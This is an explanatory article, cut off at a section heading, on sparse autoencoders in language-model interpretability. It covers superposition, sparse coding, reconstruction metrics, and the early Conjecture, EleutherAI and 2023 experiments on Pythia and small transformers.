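# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting language models: their first use and the search for more faithful reconstructions

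## Superposition, sparse coding and how a reconstruction is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts a person can name. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by looking inside it. An SAE takes a list of numbers from the middle of a language model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing, such as Arabic script, court cases or an open bracket that needs closing.

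Researchers first applied SAEs to language models between 2022 and 2023 and still use them. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The reconstructions have never matched the original activations exactly, and the mismatch makes the language model's predictions worse. Much of the research since 2023 has tried to reduce this mismatch without using more directions at a time. Determining whether a closer match also makes the directions more meaningful is a separate, harder problem.

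### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in that list, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the layer's neurons. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

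Both kinds of layer read the current vector through a linear map and add their result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small open models used in early SAE work, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

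An activation vector is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. It can come from the residual stream, the neurons of an MLP layer, or the output of an MLP or attention layer. Researchers usually train an SAE on vectors from only one such place.

The residual stream carries the results of far more neurons than it has dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The stream also has no natural axes. If every vector in it were rotated, and all the matrices that read from it and write to it were rotated to match, the model would behave identically. There is therefore no reason to expect the 37th number in the stream to mean anything in particular. MLP neurons are more promising because the nonlinearity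 acts on each one separately, which encourages meaning to line up with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Individual neurons in language models mostly do not correspond to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They are a serious obstacle because, when this one is active, the model could be processing any of four unrelated kinds of text.

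The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out in detail. It assumes that a model represents features, which are properties of the input such as "this is Korean", as directions in the space of activation vectors. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A model can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. These overlaps cause interference, because an active feature also looks like a faint trace of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. If most features are absent most of the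 time, the benefit of representing more of them usually outweighs the interference.

To see whether networks really do this, Elhage, Hume and their co-authors trained tiny ones on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each network receives a list $x$ of feature values. A value is zero with some fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter one, $h = Wx$, and then tries to get the original back:

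$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When a network has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the number it stores depends on sparsity. If all features are always present, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular axes and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU stores only the two most important features at any level of sparsity.

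The pentagon's geometry shows why sparsity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144. If one feature is active with strength 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and the two farther features have readings of −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a bias of −0.31 cancels the small positive ones, so only the correct feature remains, at 0.69 instead of 1. The network can correct this by making its direction vectors longer. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, both with strength 1, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the same bias and the ReLU, only the inactive feature remains. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are active together on only about 8% of inputs, so the network still benefits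 overall, whereas dense features are active together on every input.

These experiments prove that superposition can occur, but not that it explains what happens in large models. According to the same paper, it is "very unclear" what generalises to real networks. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken's team trained language models with activations so sparse that superposition could not arise, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this using the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is about 0.7.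 Training for good predictions therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features. This result is a large part of the reason the Anthropic group stopped trying to build models with monosemantic neurons and began decomposing ordinary models after training.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the model represents some of its computation in a way that the superposition hypothesis does not describe.

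### Sparse dictionary learning

If the hypothesis is roughly right, every activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a large, fixed and unknown set, and the task is to find the set. This is an old problem, known as sparse dictionary learning or sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field studied in the 1990s. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, state it for language models as follows. Suppose the activation vectors are sparse combinations of ground-truth features that nobody can observe. Find a dictionary such that each of those features has a close match somewhere in it. In symbols, for an activation vector $x$ of $n$ numbers:

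$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant bias vector. The $d_i$ are $M$ directions of length one, with $M$ usually much larger than $n$. The strengths $f_i(x)$ are never negative, and nearly all of them should be zero for any given $x$.

Both the directions and the strengths are unknown, and the strengths would be hard to find even if the directions were known. With 512 numbers in $x$ and 4,096 directions, there are eight times as many unknowns as equations, so infinitely many sets of strengths fit perfectly. Requiring most strengths to be zero makes it possible to choose among them. This problem is called compressed sensing, and solving it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Classical dictionary learning approximates the solution, typically by relaxing the problem or by a greedy search.

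Bricken and his co-authors tried several of the classical methods but chose the SAE, a cruder approximation, for two reasons. The first was scale, since they wanted to train on 8 billion activation vectors. The second was that a very strong search might recover information from the activations that the language model itself cannot access, since the model is certainly not solving NP-hard problems between layers. An SAE has nearly the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be able to separate features about as well as one. However, it makes mistakes that a more thorough search could avoid.

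### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has one hidden layer of $M$ units, called latents. Its encoder turns the activation vector into latent values and its decoder turns the latent values back into an activation vector:

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ works as a template for one latent. Its dot product with $x$ measures how strongly $x$ points along the template, and adding the latent's entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$ gives the pre-activation $z_i$. The activation function, here ReLU, turns each pre-activation into a latent value $f_i$ and so determines which latents are active. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction $d_i$, and together the columns form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent value, then adds the results and the constant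 $b_{\text{dec}}$ to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Because $\hat{x}$ is a sum, a researcher can remove one latent's contribution by subtracting $f_i d_i$.

Bricken's group subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ before encoding, while Cunningham and colleagues use a single matrix for the encoder and decoder, so each template is the same as its direction. Training adjusts all these parameters to reduce the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping few latents active. If nothing encouraged sparsity, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy its input perfectly without explaining anything. The original recipe encourages sparsity with an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the latent values, but this penalty introduces a bias of its own.

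Older papers call the latents "features", which causes confusion. A latent is something the SAE has learned, while a feature is something the language model represents, whether or not any latent matches it.

A made-up case with five latents shows how far the two can differ. On some token, the latents' pre-activations are 3.1, 0.2, 1.7, −0.4 and 0.9. Only the features for latents 1 and 3 are present, with strengths of exactly 3.1 and 1.7. The positive values on latents 2 and 5 are the same kind of interference as in the pentagon example.

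| Latent | Feature present? | Pre-activation | After ReLU | After ReLU, with every bias lowered by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | no | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | no | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

ReLU removes only negative values, so it keeps four latents when only two are correct. Latents 2 and 5 are false positives. An SAE can remove them by learning lower encoder biases, as in the last column, but this also reduces the two correct values to 2.2 and 0.8. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy illustration of this trade-off to explain why plain ReLU is a poor fit for SAEs, because it has difficulty being both sparse and accurate about magnitudes.

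### Measures of sparsity and fidelity

Ideally, we would score an SAE by checking its dictionary against the language model's true features, but nobody knows what those are. As Chanin (2026) stresses in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the field therefore has to rely on proxies. The basic ones measure how few latents an SAE uses and how much its reconstruction loses.

Sparsity is easy to measure with L0, the number of active latents averaged over tokens. A lower L0 means a sparser code. On the single token above, the ReLU SAE has an L0 of 4, and the version with lowered biases has an L0 of 2. SAEs for language models usually have an L0 between 20 and 200, with dictionaries of thousands of latents or more.

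The most direct measure of fidelity is the mean squared error (MSE), the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ averaged over many tokens. Some authors also divide by the number of dimensions. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat the five directions in the example as perpendicular and ignore the decoder's constant. The plain ReLU version is then off by 0.2 on latent 2 and 0.9 on latent 5, for a squared error of 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85. The version with lowered biases is off by 0.9 on each correct latent, for a squared error of 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62.

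A raw squared error means little on its own, because activation vectors are much larger in some models and layers than in others. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes the scale by dividing by the error of a trivial guess, one that always predicts the average activation vector $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means one no better than the trivial guess. One minus the FVU is the variance explained. If the denominator in the example were 12.5 (the squared length of the true vector, $3.1^2 + 1.7^2$), the two versions would have FVUs of 0.068 and 0.13. Some papers call the FVU normalised MSE. One weakness is that a few enormous activations can dominate the average.

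Mean squared error (MSE) is steadier than the more ambitious measures that researchers have proposed since. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs on the same layer of Google's Gemma-2-2b and scored each at 28 points during training. None of the measures of latent quality in SAEBench, the standard test suite, separated the four as cleanly as MSE did. But MSE may still measure the wrong thing, because it weights all directions in activation space equally, while the language model's output may depend heavily on some directions and not at all on others. A small error in a direction that matters could therefore distort the output more than a large error elsewhere.

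Researchers test for this damage by splicing the reconstruction into the language model. They run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation vector at the SAE's layer with its reconstruction, and let the remaining layers continue from it. They then measure the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. If the loss is normally 3.0 and rises to 3.3 with the reconstruction in place, papers report the difference of 0.3 as the delta loss.

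Many papers instead convert it into a percentage, the loss recovered. They run the model a third time with the activation vector deleted, usually by setting it to zero, and ask how much of the harm from deletion the reconstruction avoids:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%. If zeroing the vector raises the loss to 10.0, the SAE in the example scores (10.0 − 3.3) / (10.0 − 3.0) = 95.7%. But the score depends heavily on how much deleting the vector raises the loss. If deletion instead meant substituting the average activation vector, and this raised the loss only to 5.0, the same SAE would score (5.0 − 3.3) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 85%, even though its reconstructions would still raise the loss by 0.3.

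This matters most in the residual stream, where zeroing the vector wipes out everything the model has computed up to that point and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) spliced an SAE with 16 million latents into OpenAI's GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the spliced model's loss was what one would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They consider this equivalent amount of training compute the more natural measure. The percentage of loss recovered is still fine for ranking SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, since they share a baseline, but it is of little use for comparisons across layers, models or kinds of deletion.

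### Comparing at equal sparsity

Any SAE can reconstruct more accurately by giving up sparsity. In the five-latent example, the squared error is 0.85 with four active latents and 1.62 with two. Judged by error alone, the first version is better, although half of its active latents are false. Any vector of $n$ numbers can be written exactly using $n$ independent directions, so reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the dimension of the activation vector, as Gao and colleagues note.

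A fidelity score is nearly uninformative without the L0 at which it was measured. Suppose one method reaches an FVU of 0.20 at an L0 of 40 and a rival reaches 0.15 at an L0 of 80. The rival may be better, or its error may be lower only because it activates twice as many latents. Researchers therefore usually train SAEs with each method at several sparsity levels, from very sparse to fairly dense, and plot fidelity against L0. The resulting curve is the method's Pareto frontier, the best fidelity it reaches at each level of sparsity. A new method is a clear improvement if it has higher fidelity than the old one at every L0. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how sparse an SAE the user wants.

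In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) recommend such a sweep over the usual range of L0, from 20 to 200, for every measure of SAE quality, not only reconstruction, because many of the measures vary with sparsity. Below an L0 of about 100, the seven kinds of SAE they trained differed clearly in loss recovered. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences were very small, so a comparison made only in that range would have missed most of the progress since 2023.

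Comparing SAEs at equal L0 is still not quite fair if their dictionaries differ in size, because an SAE with more directions to choose from can find a better fit with the same number of active latents. Gao's group describes the extreme case, in which an infinitely large dictionary, with a direction for every possible activation vector, would reconstruct perfectly with a single active latent but reveal nothing about how the model works. Careful comparisons therefore also fix either the dictionary size or the computing power used for training. Karvonen and colleagues treat a good sparsity-fidelity curve as "necessary but not sufficient" because of the same thought experiment.

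## The first experiments, up to mid-2023

Researchers used sparse coding on images and words long before they used it on language models. In 1996 and 1997, the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to small patches of nature photographs. They gave the algorithm no information about what the photographs contained, yet the dictionary it learned consisted mostly of short edges at particular positions and angles. Cells in the early visual cortex respond to very similar patterns.

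### Sparse codes for words

Language researchers later tried the same idea on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and are computed from statistics about which words occur near each other. The individual numbers mean very little, but a sparse code can split the embedding of "apple" into a fruit part, a dessert part and a larger part for phones and computers.

*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) used an autoencoder for this, turning GloVe and word2vec embeddings of 300 numbers into 1,000 latents with values between 0 and 1. To test whether the latents meant anything, the team showed crowd workers the four words with the highest values on a latent, mixed with one word that had a low value, and asked them to pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Workers succeeded 23% of the time on the original GloVe dimensions and 68% of the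 time on the latents. For word2vec, the figure rose from 26% to 75%. An earlier sparse coding method with no encoder reached 28% for GloVe and 42% for word2vec.

The SPINE team also tried an L1 penalty, which later became standard for language models, but rejected it because a penalty strong enough to produce coherent latents made reconstruction worse. They instead penalised latents whose average value was too high, and individual values that were not close to 0 or 1.

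A word embedding is the same in every sentence, whereas a transformer's activation vectors depend on context. Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to these vectors in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They learned one dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT, a transformer from 2018, because each layer adds to the output of the earlier ones. Their objective was close to that of an SAE with an L1 penalty, but they had no encoder. They found the strengths by iterative optimisation, which took about 1,000 steps for each batch of vectors instead of the single step an SAE's encoder needs.

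One of their directions came to represent "left" as a verb. At the bottom of the network, its strength was the same for every sense of the word. By layer 4, its strength alone separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, against 96.3% for a copy of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. The comparison somewhat favors the direction, since the fine-tuned model had to label every word and not just "left". Another direction responded to converted measurements such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest activations were on such measurements at layer 6, but 95.5% were at layer 10.

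The group also tested their interpretations on sentences they wrote. A direction that seemed to represent runs of adjectives had a strength of 9.5 on its best example and 9.2 after they swapped in different adjectives. Its strength was 0 on an unrelated sentence that had quotation marks like the original.

### Toy data with known features

*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture, first applied SAEs to language models in December 2022. Anthropic's work on toy models had recently made superposition look likely, and they wanted a way to undo it that needed little compute. They started with artificial data because they could check the answer.

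They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the true features, so there were twice as many features as dimensions. Each artificial activation vector was a sum of five features on average, each with a random strength. To imitate real data, they made some features much more common than others and made some pairs tend to occur together. They drew correlated random numbers, one for each feature, and converted them into probabilities. They then shrank the probabilities exponentially along the list of features and rescaled them to keep the average at five active features.

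Their SAE used a ReLU and had no constant in its decoder. The loss was the reconstruction error plus the sparsity term

$$\frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the L1 coefficient, which sets the strength of the penalty. The division by $M$, the number of latents, looked harmless but later caused trouble.

To score the result, they introduced mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For each true feature $g$ in the set $G$, they found the most similar direction $d$ in the learned dictionary $D$, then averaged these best matches:

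$$\text{MMCS}(G, D) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\,\max_{d \in D}\,\cos(g, d)$$

If there were three true features with best matches of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.32, the MMCS would be 0.75. The order of the latents doesn't matter, and the dictionary can be larger than the set of features. A dictionary of 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space would score about 0.2, which is roughly the lowest score to expect. The MMCS doesn't penalize learned directions that match no true feature, or several latents that have learned the same one. It also can't distinguish three fair matches from two excellent ones and a failure, since both can average 0.75.

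The SAE recovered nearly all the true features. This surprised the Conjecture researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions. That did happen when the L1 coefficient was too low. So even in this clean setting, they could not use reconstruction error to tell whether an SAE had found the right dictionary.

Recovery was good for L1 coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3. The SAE also found almost all of the true features when it had anywhere from one to eight times as many latents as there were features, and the MMCS declined only slowly as the dictionary grew. This was encouraging because nobody knows how many features a language model has, and it suggested that researchers could choose a dictionary that was too big.

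### Three tests for use without the answer

A language model has no known features to compare with, so the Conjecture team looked for other signs that the dictionary size and L1 coefficient were right. They proposed three and checked each on the toy data.

The first sign was dead latents, which never activate. In the toy data, these almost never appeared when the dictionary had no more latents than there were true features. They appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. A researcher could therefore increase the dictionary size and the penalty until latents began to die. The largest setting without dead latents had as many latents as true features and an L1 coefficient of 0.177, well inside the good range.

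They called the second sign "loss stickiness". As they raised the L1 coefficient, the reconstruction error stayed roughly level for a while and then jumped. The sparsity term also levelled off for a while before falling to zero, at which point no latents were active. Recovery was good at coefficients where both were level.

For the third, they trained dictionaries of different sizes and computed the MMCS between each dictionary and the larger ones. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two dictionaries that agree have probably both found the true features. Agreement should peak when the smaller dictionary is the right size, because one that is too large will have dead latents that match nothing, and one that is too small may learn blends of features that the larger dictionary keeps apart. The argument about small dictionaries is weak, because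 a small dictionary might instead learn only the most common features, which the larger dictionary would also contain. High agreement would then show that the directions were real, but not that the dictionary was complete.

### The first trial on a language model

The team then trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters, which they had trained on Wikipedia. Its residual stream had 256 dimensions. None of the three tests gave the result they had expected based on the toy data.

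No latents died, even in the largest dictionary, which had 102,400. Taken at face value, this meant that the model had more than 100,000 features, or over 400 for every dimension of its residual stream. The losses dropped sharply at around 1,024 latents, the number of neurons in the MLP layer, but gave no clear sign of a correct dictionary size. The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) between dictionaries never went above about 0.4, so SAEs of different sizes were mostly learning different directions.

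The Conjecture report lists many possible reasons. The dictionaries might have been too small, or training might have ended after the losses settled but before the directions did. The toy data might have been too easy, with only two features per dimension and no background noise. Its true features also pointed in all directions, while MLP activations are mostly positive. The most worrying possibility was that real features do not have fixed directions, in which case more training would not help. A researcher at Anthropic, where a team was already working on similar autoencoders, replied that they had also seen clear bends in the loss on synthetic data but none so far on real data.

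The method also looked very expensive because there seemed to be so many features. If the ratio held for large models, training the SAEs might cost more than training the models themselves. The Conjecture team therefore grew more interested in building models without superposition, the approach that Anthropic's researchers later gave up.

In a later comment on the report, Sharkey remarked that the L1 penalty probably makes latent values too small, and listed several regrets. The first was dividing the sparsity term by the number of latents. If one SAE has twice as many latents as another but the same total activity, the division halves its penalty, so the L1 coefficient has to double to compensate. This is why larger dictionaries had seemed to need larger coefficients in the original experiments, and it made good settings harder to find. It may also have contributed to the absence of dead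 latents, since at the same coefficient, the penalty on the same total activity was 100 times weaker with 102,400 latents than with 1,024.

Sharkey also strongly suspected that the language-model SAEs were undertrained, and regretted publishing a specific number of features. The report had called the evidence for the figure "very weak, tentative", but many readers took the figure more seriously. With a weakened penalty and too little training, the absence of dead latents is almost no evidence of how many features the model had.

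### A smaller model and the public replications

In April 2023 the three published a short set of slides, *Minor sparse coding update* (2023), on work from January and February. This time they used a tiny language model, with a 16-dimensional residual stream and 64 neurons in each MLP layer. They also made the toy data harder, using eight features per dimension instead of two and making feature frequency decline less steeply. The plots for the toy data and the language model now looked much more alike. The three tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, and they attributed the earlier mismatch to severe undertraining. But they had changed both the model and the toy data, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from better training.

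Sharkey and colleagues also examined what the latents responded to. One activated on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another on Greek letters, and another on the 9 in years such as 1985. In a random sample of 31 latents, they marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responded to both "Eqs" and words about the brain. Some of the others also responded to unrelated text, such as a latent for August and March that activated on "section". From labels like these they estimated that about 600 latents had a single, easily described meaning. They had not yet labelled neurons or random directions in the same way, so the estimate had no baseline.

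Conjecture's code was proprietary. In June 2023 Logan Riggs and Hoagy Cunningham, working with the open research group EleutherAI, reproduced the toy results and released their own code. Two weeks later, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023) extended the replication to a transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons per MLP layer. With the L1 penalty no longer divided by dictionary size, the same L1 coefficient worked across a wide range of dictionary sizes.

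In this replication, most of the latents in a 512-latent dictionary had a nearly identical counterpart in larger dictionaries. Most of those in a 2,048-latent dictionary did not, and their best matches had similarities of 0.25 to 0.4, about what random directions would produce. But the larger dictionary still had more latents with excellent matches, so it had found more directions in common with other SAEs. Its MMCS was lower because the average included all the latents that matched nothing, many of which never activated. More training made the dictionaries more similar, but so slowly that it was unclear whether they would ever fully converge.

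The directions were spread across many neurons rather than simply corresponding to individual ones. By one measure of this spread, the well-matched directions involved about 85 of the 128 neurons, slightly more than the 82 for a random direction.

### Pythia-70M and the first comparison with other methods

The next experiment was on EleutherAI's Pythia-70M. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Logan Riggs (2023) trained two dictionaries on a layer of 2,048 MLP neurons and kept the latents that closely matched between the two.

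Riggs studied one of these latents in detail. It activated on dollar signs that open a formula in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. Its strongest activations were about 5, while the dollar sign in "$100 billion tariff" reached only 0.14. Adding the word "sold" to the text sharply reduced the activation, and adding mathematical words increased it. Subtracting the latent's contribution from the model's activations changed the model's predictions mainly on LaTeX text. The latent drew on perhaps 3 to 80 neurons, depending on the threshold, so it wasn't just a copy of a neuron that already had a clear meaning.

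Riggs acknowledged that this latent could be cherry-picked and spent about two minutes on each of the 70 best-matched latents. Those with weaker matches tended to look more polysemantic, and most of the worst-matched ones were dead. However, later dictionaries trained on more data contained meaningful latents without a match, so filtering latents by agreement between two SAEs also discards some good ones.

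A few days later, in *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream* (2023), Riggs reported more than 3,000 latents in the residual stream, with clearer effects on the model's output. Removing a latent that represented title case lowered the log-probability of " Of" in a title by 4, making it about 55 times less likely. Most latents represented single words and affected which word came next. Riggs had not yet compared the latents with any baseline.

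Hoagy Cunningham (2023), in *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, compared sparse coding with alternatives using a scoring method from OpenAI. GPT-4 read five passages on which a latent was highly active and wrote an explanation of what the latent responded to. GPT-3.5 then used only the explanation to predict the latent's value on each token of ten other passages, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. One latent scored 0.38 with an explanation about dollar signs, although it also activated on pound and euro signs. A low score can therefore result from a poor explanation even when the latent is easy to interpret.

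In an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the SAE's latents scored higher on average than neurons, random directions and the directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. Cunningham checked whether this advantage came only from the encoder biases, which set weak activations to zero. The SAE's directions still scored higher without their biases, and giving neurons and random directions similar biases did not noticeably change their scores.

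On the residual stream, the SAE's latents did no better on the main score than the stream's individual numbers, which should have no special meaning. They did better when Cunningham scored the high-activation and random passages separately. Some of the stream's individual numbers stay high throughout a passage, for example one full of figures, so an explanation such as "numeric values" can distinguish that passage from a random one even if it predicts nothing about individual tokens. This is a good reason to prefer the separate scores, though Cunningham adopted them only after seeing the disappointing result.

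*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later applied automated scoring to SAEs trained on transformers with random weights and found their latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so the patterns that make its latents interpretable must come from the text and the architecture. These scores therefore cannot show that a model learned the directions an SAE finds or that it uses them. Cunningham's comparison is still good evidence that SAE directions are easier to explain than the alternatives in the same model. The summer's experiments grew into the September 2023 paper by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, which Sharkey supervised, while Bricken's group at Anthropic was preparing its own.

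## The two papers of autumn 2023

Cunningham and colleagues released their paper in September 2023. They trained many SAEs, using little compute for each, mostly on the residual streams of two public models, and compared the latents with directions found by older methods. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their paper on 4 October. They chose a much smaller language model, used far more data and studied the results in much greater detail.

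### Tied weights and a missing knee

The SAE in the September paper is about as simple as the method allows:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^\top f$$

Each row of $M$ is both a latent's encoder direction and its decoder direction. Cunningham's team tied the two because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the one that represents it. Tying also halves the memory an SAE needs and gives each latent a single direction to interpret. Tying did not harm results on the residual stream, but it sometimes made them worse on MLP activations.

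Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i$$

while keeping every row of $M$ at length one. Without that rule, the SAE could make its directions longer and its latent values smaller, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. The team trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors from Pythia-70M or Pythia-410M, and a run took less than an hour on a single GPU.

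They then varied $\alpha$ and plotted the fraction of variance unexplained against L0. The curves had no knee where the error stopped falling steeply and leveled off. One might expect a knee if activation vectors contained some definite number of features, because the error would fall steeply only until the SAE had that many active latents. The team took its absence as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, though they thought it would take many more experiments to confirm this. Without a knee, they also couldn't use the losses to choose the penalty, which had been a problem in Conjecture's first trial on a language model too.

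With a suitable penalty, dictionaries trained on the residual stream could have at least four times as many latents as dimensions before some latents began to die. MLP layers were much harder. In one dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents were active enough to score, which left fewer usable latents than neurons. Many latents died even without a penalty. The team suspected the cause was the MLP's nonlinearity, which leaves much of the input space empty, so a latent can easily get stuck where it hardly ever activates. Separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more latents alive, but did not solve the problem outside the early layers.

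### Automated interpretability scores

To score thousands of latents, the team used the method from Cunningham's summer post. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had devised it at OpenAI for the neurons of GPT-2, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 explains a latent from examples, GPT-3.5 predicts the latent's values from the explanation alone, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. The examples were 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, with the latent's values rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The team gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest values and computed each correlation over 640 tokens from other fragments.

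The team skipped any latent that activated on fewer than 20 fragments. They used GPT-3.5 for the predictions because the method requires a model's output probabilities, which OpenAI provided at the time for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4.

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the latent, and 0 means they are useless. The first five latents of one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, illustrate the range of scores. Latents for the number 5 and for words beginning with "w" scored 0.57 and 0.55. One for parts of people's names scored 0.33, and one for legal terms scored 0.19. GPT-4's explanation of the remaining latent, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

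The main comparison covered the residual stream at each of Pythia-70M's six layers, with 150 directions from each method. The alternatives to the sparse autoencoder were the stream's individual numbers, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activation vectors vary most. ICA finds directions along which the distribution of values differs as much as possible from a bell curve, so it tends to pick out directions where the values are usually near zero and occasionally large. This may explain why ICA did best of the alternatives.

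In the early layers, SAE latents scored far higher than all of these. By the fifth layer, they scored about the same as ICA's directions, and in the last layer they were barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham's team suggested that SAEs or the scoring method might work less well in later layers. Later layers build on earlier ones, so they may represent more complicated things. Also, the best description of a late latent is often what it makes the model predict next, which GPT-4 wasn't shown. The team did find understandable latents in the last layer by hand, so the scoring is probably at least part of the problem.

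They also checked whether the SAE's advantage in the early layers was an artefact. Scoring on random fragments alone lowered all the scores, but the SAE stayed ahead, especially in those layers. The advantage might also have come from the negative bias of SAE latents, which filters out weak activations that PCA and ICA directions keep. Limiting PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions per token as the SAE closed only a small part of the gap.

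Dictionary size, by contrast, hardly affected the scores. SAEs scored well even when they had fewer latents than the stream had dimensions, although they reconstructed less of each activation vector. A high average score therefore doesn't mean that a dictionary is close to complete.

### How much the scores can bear

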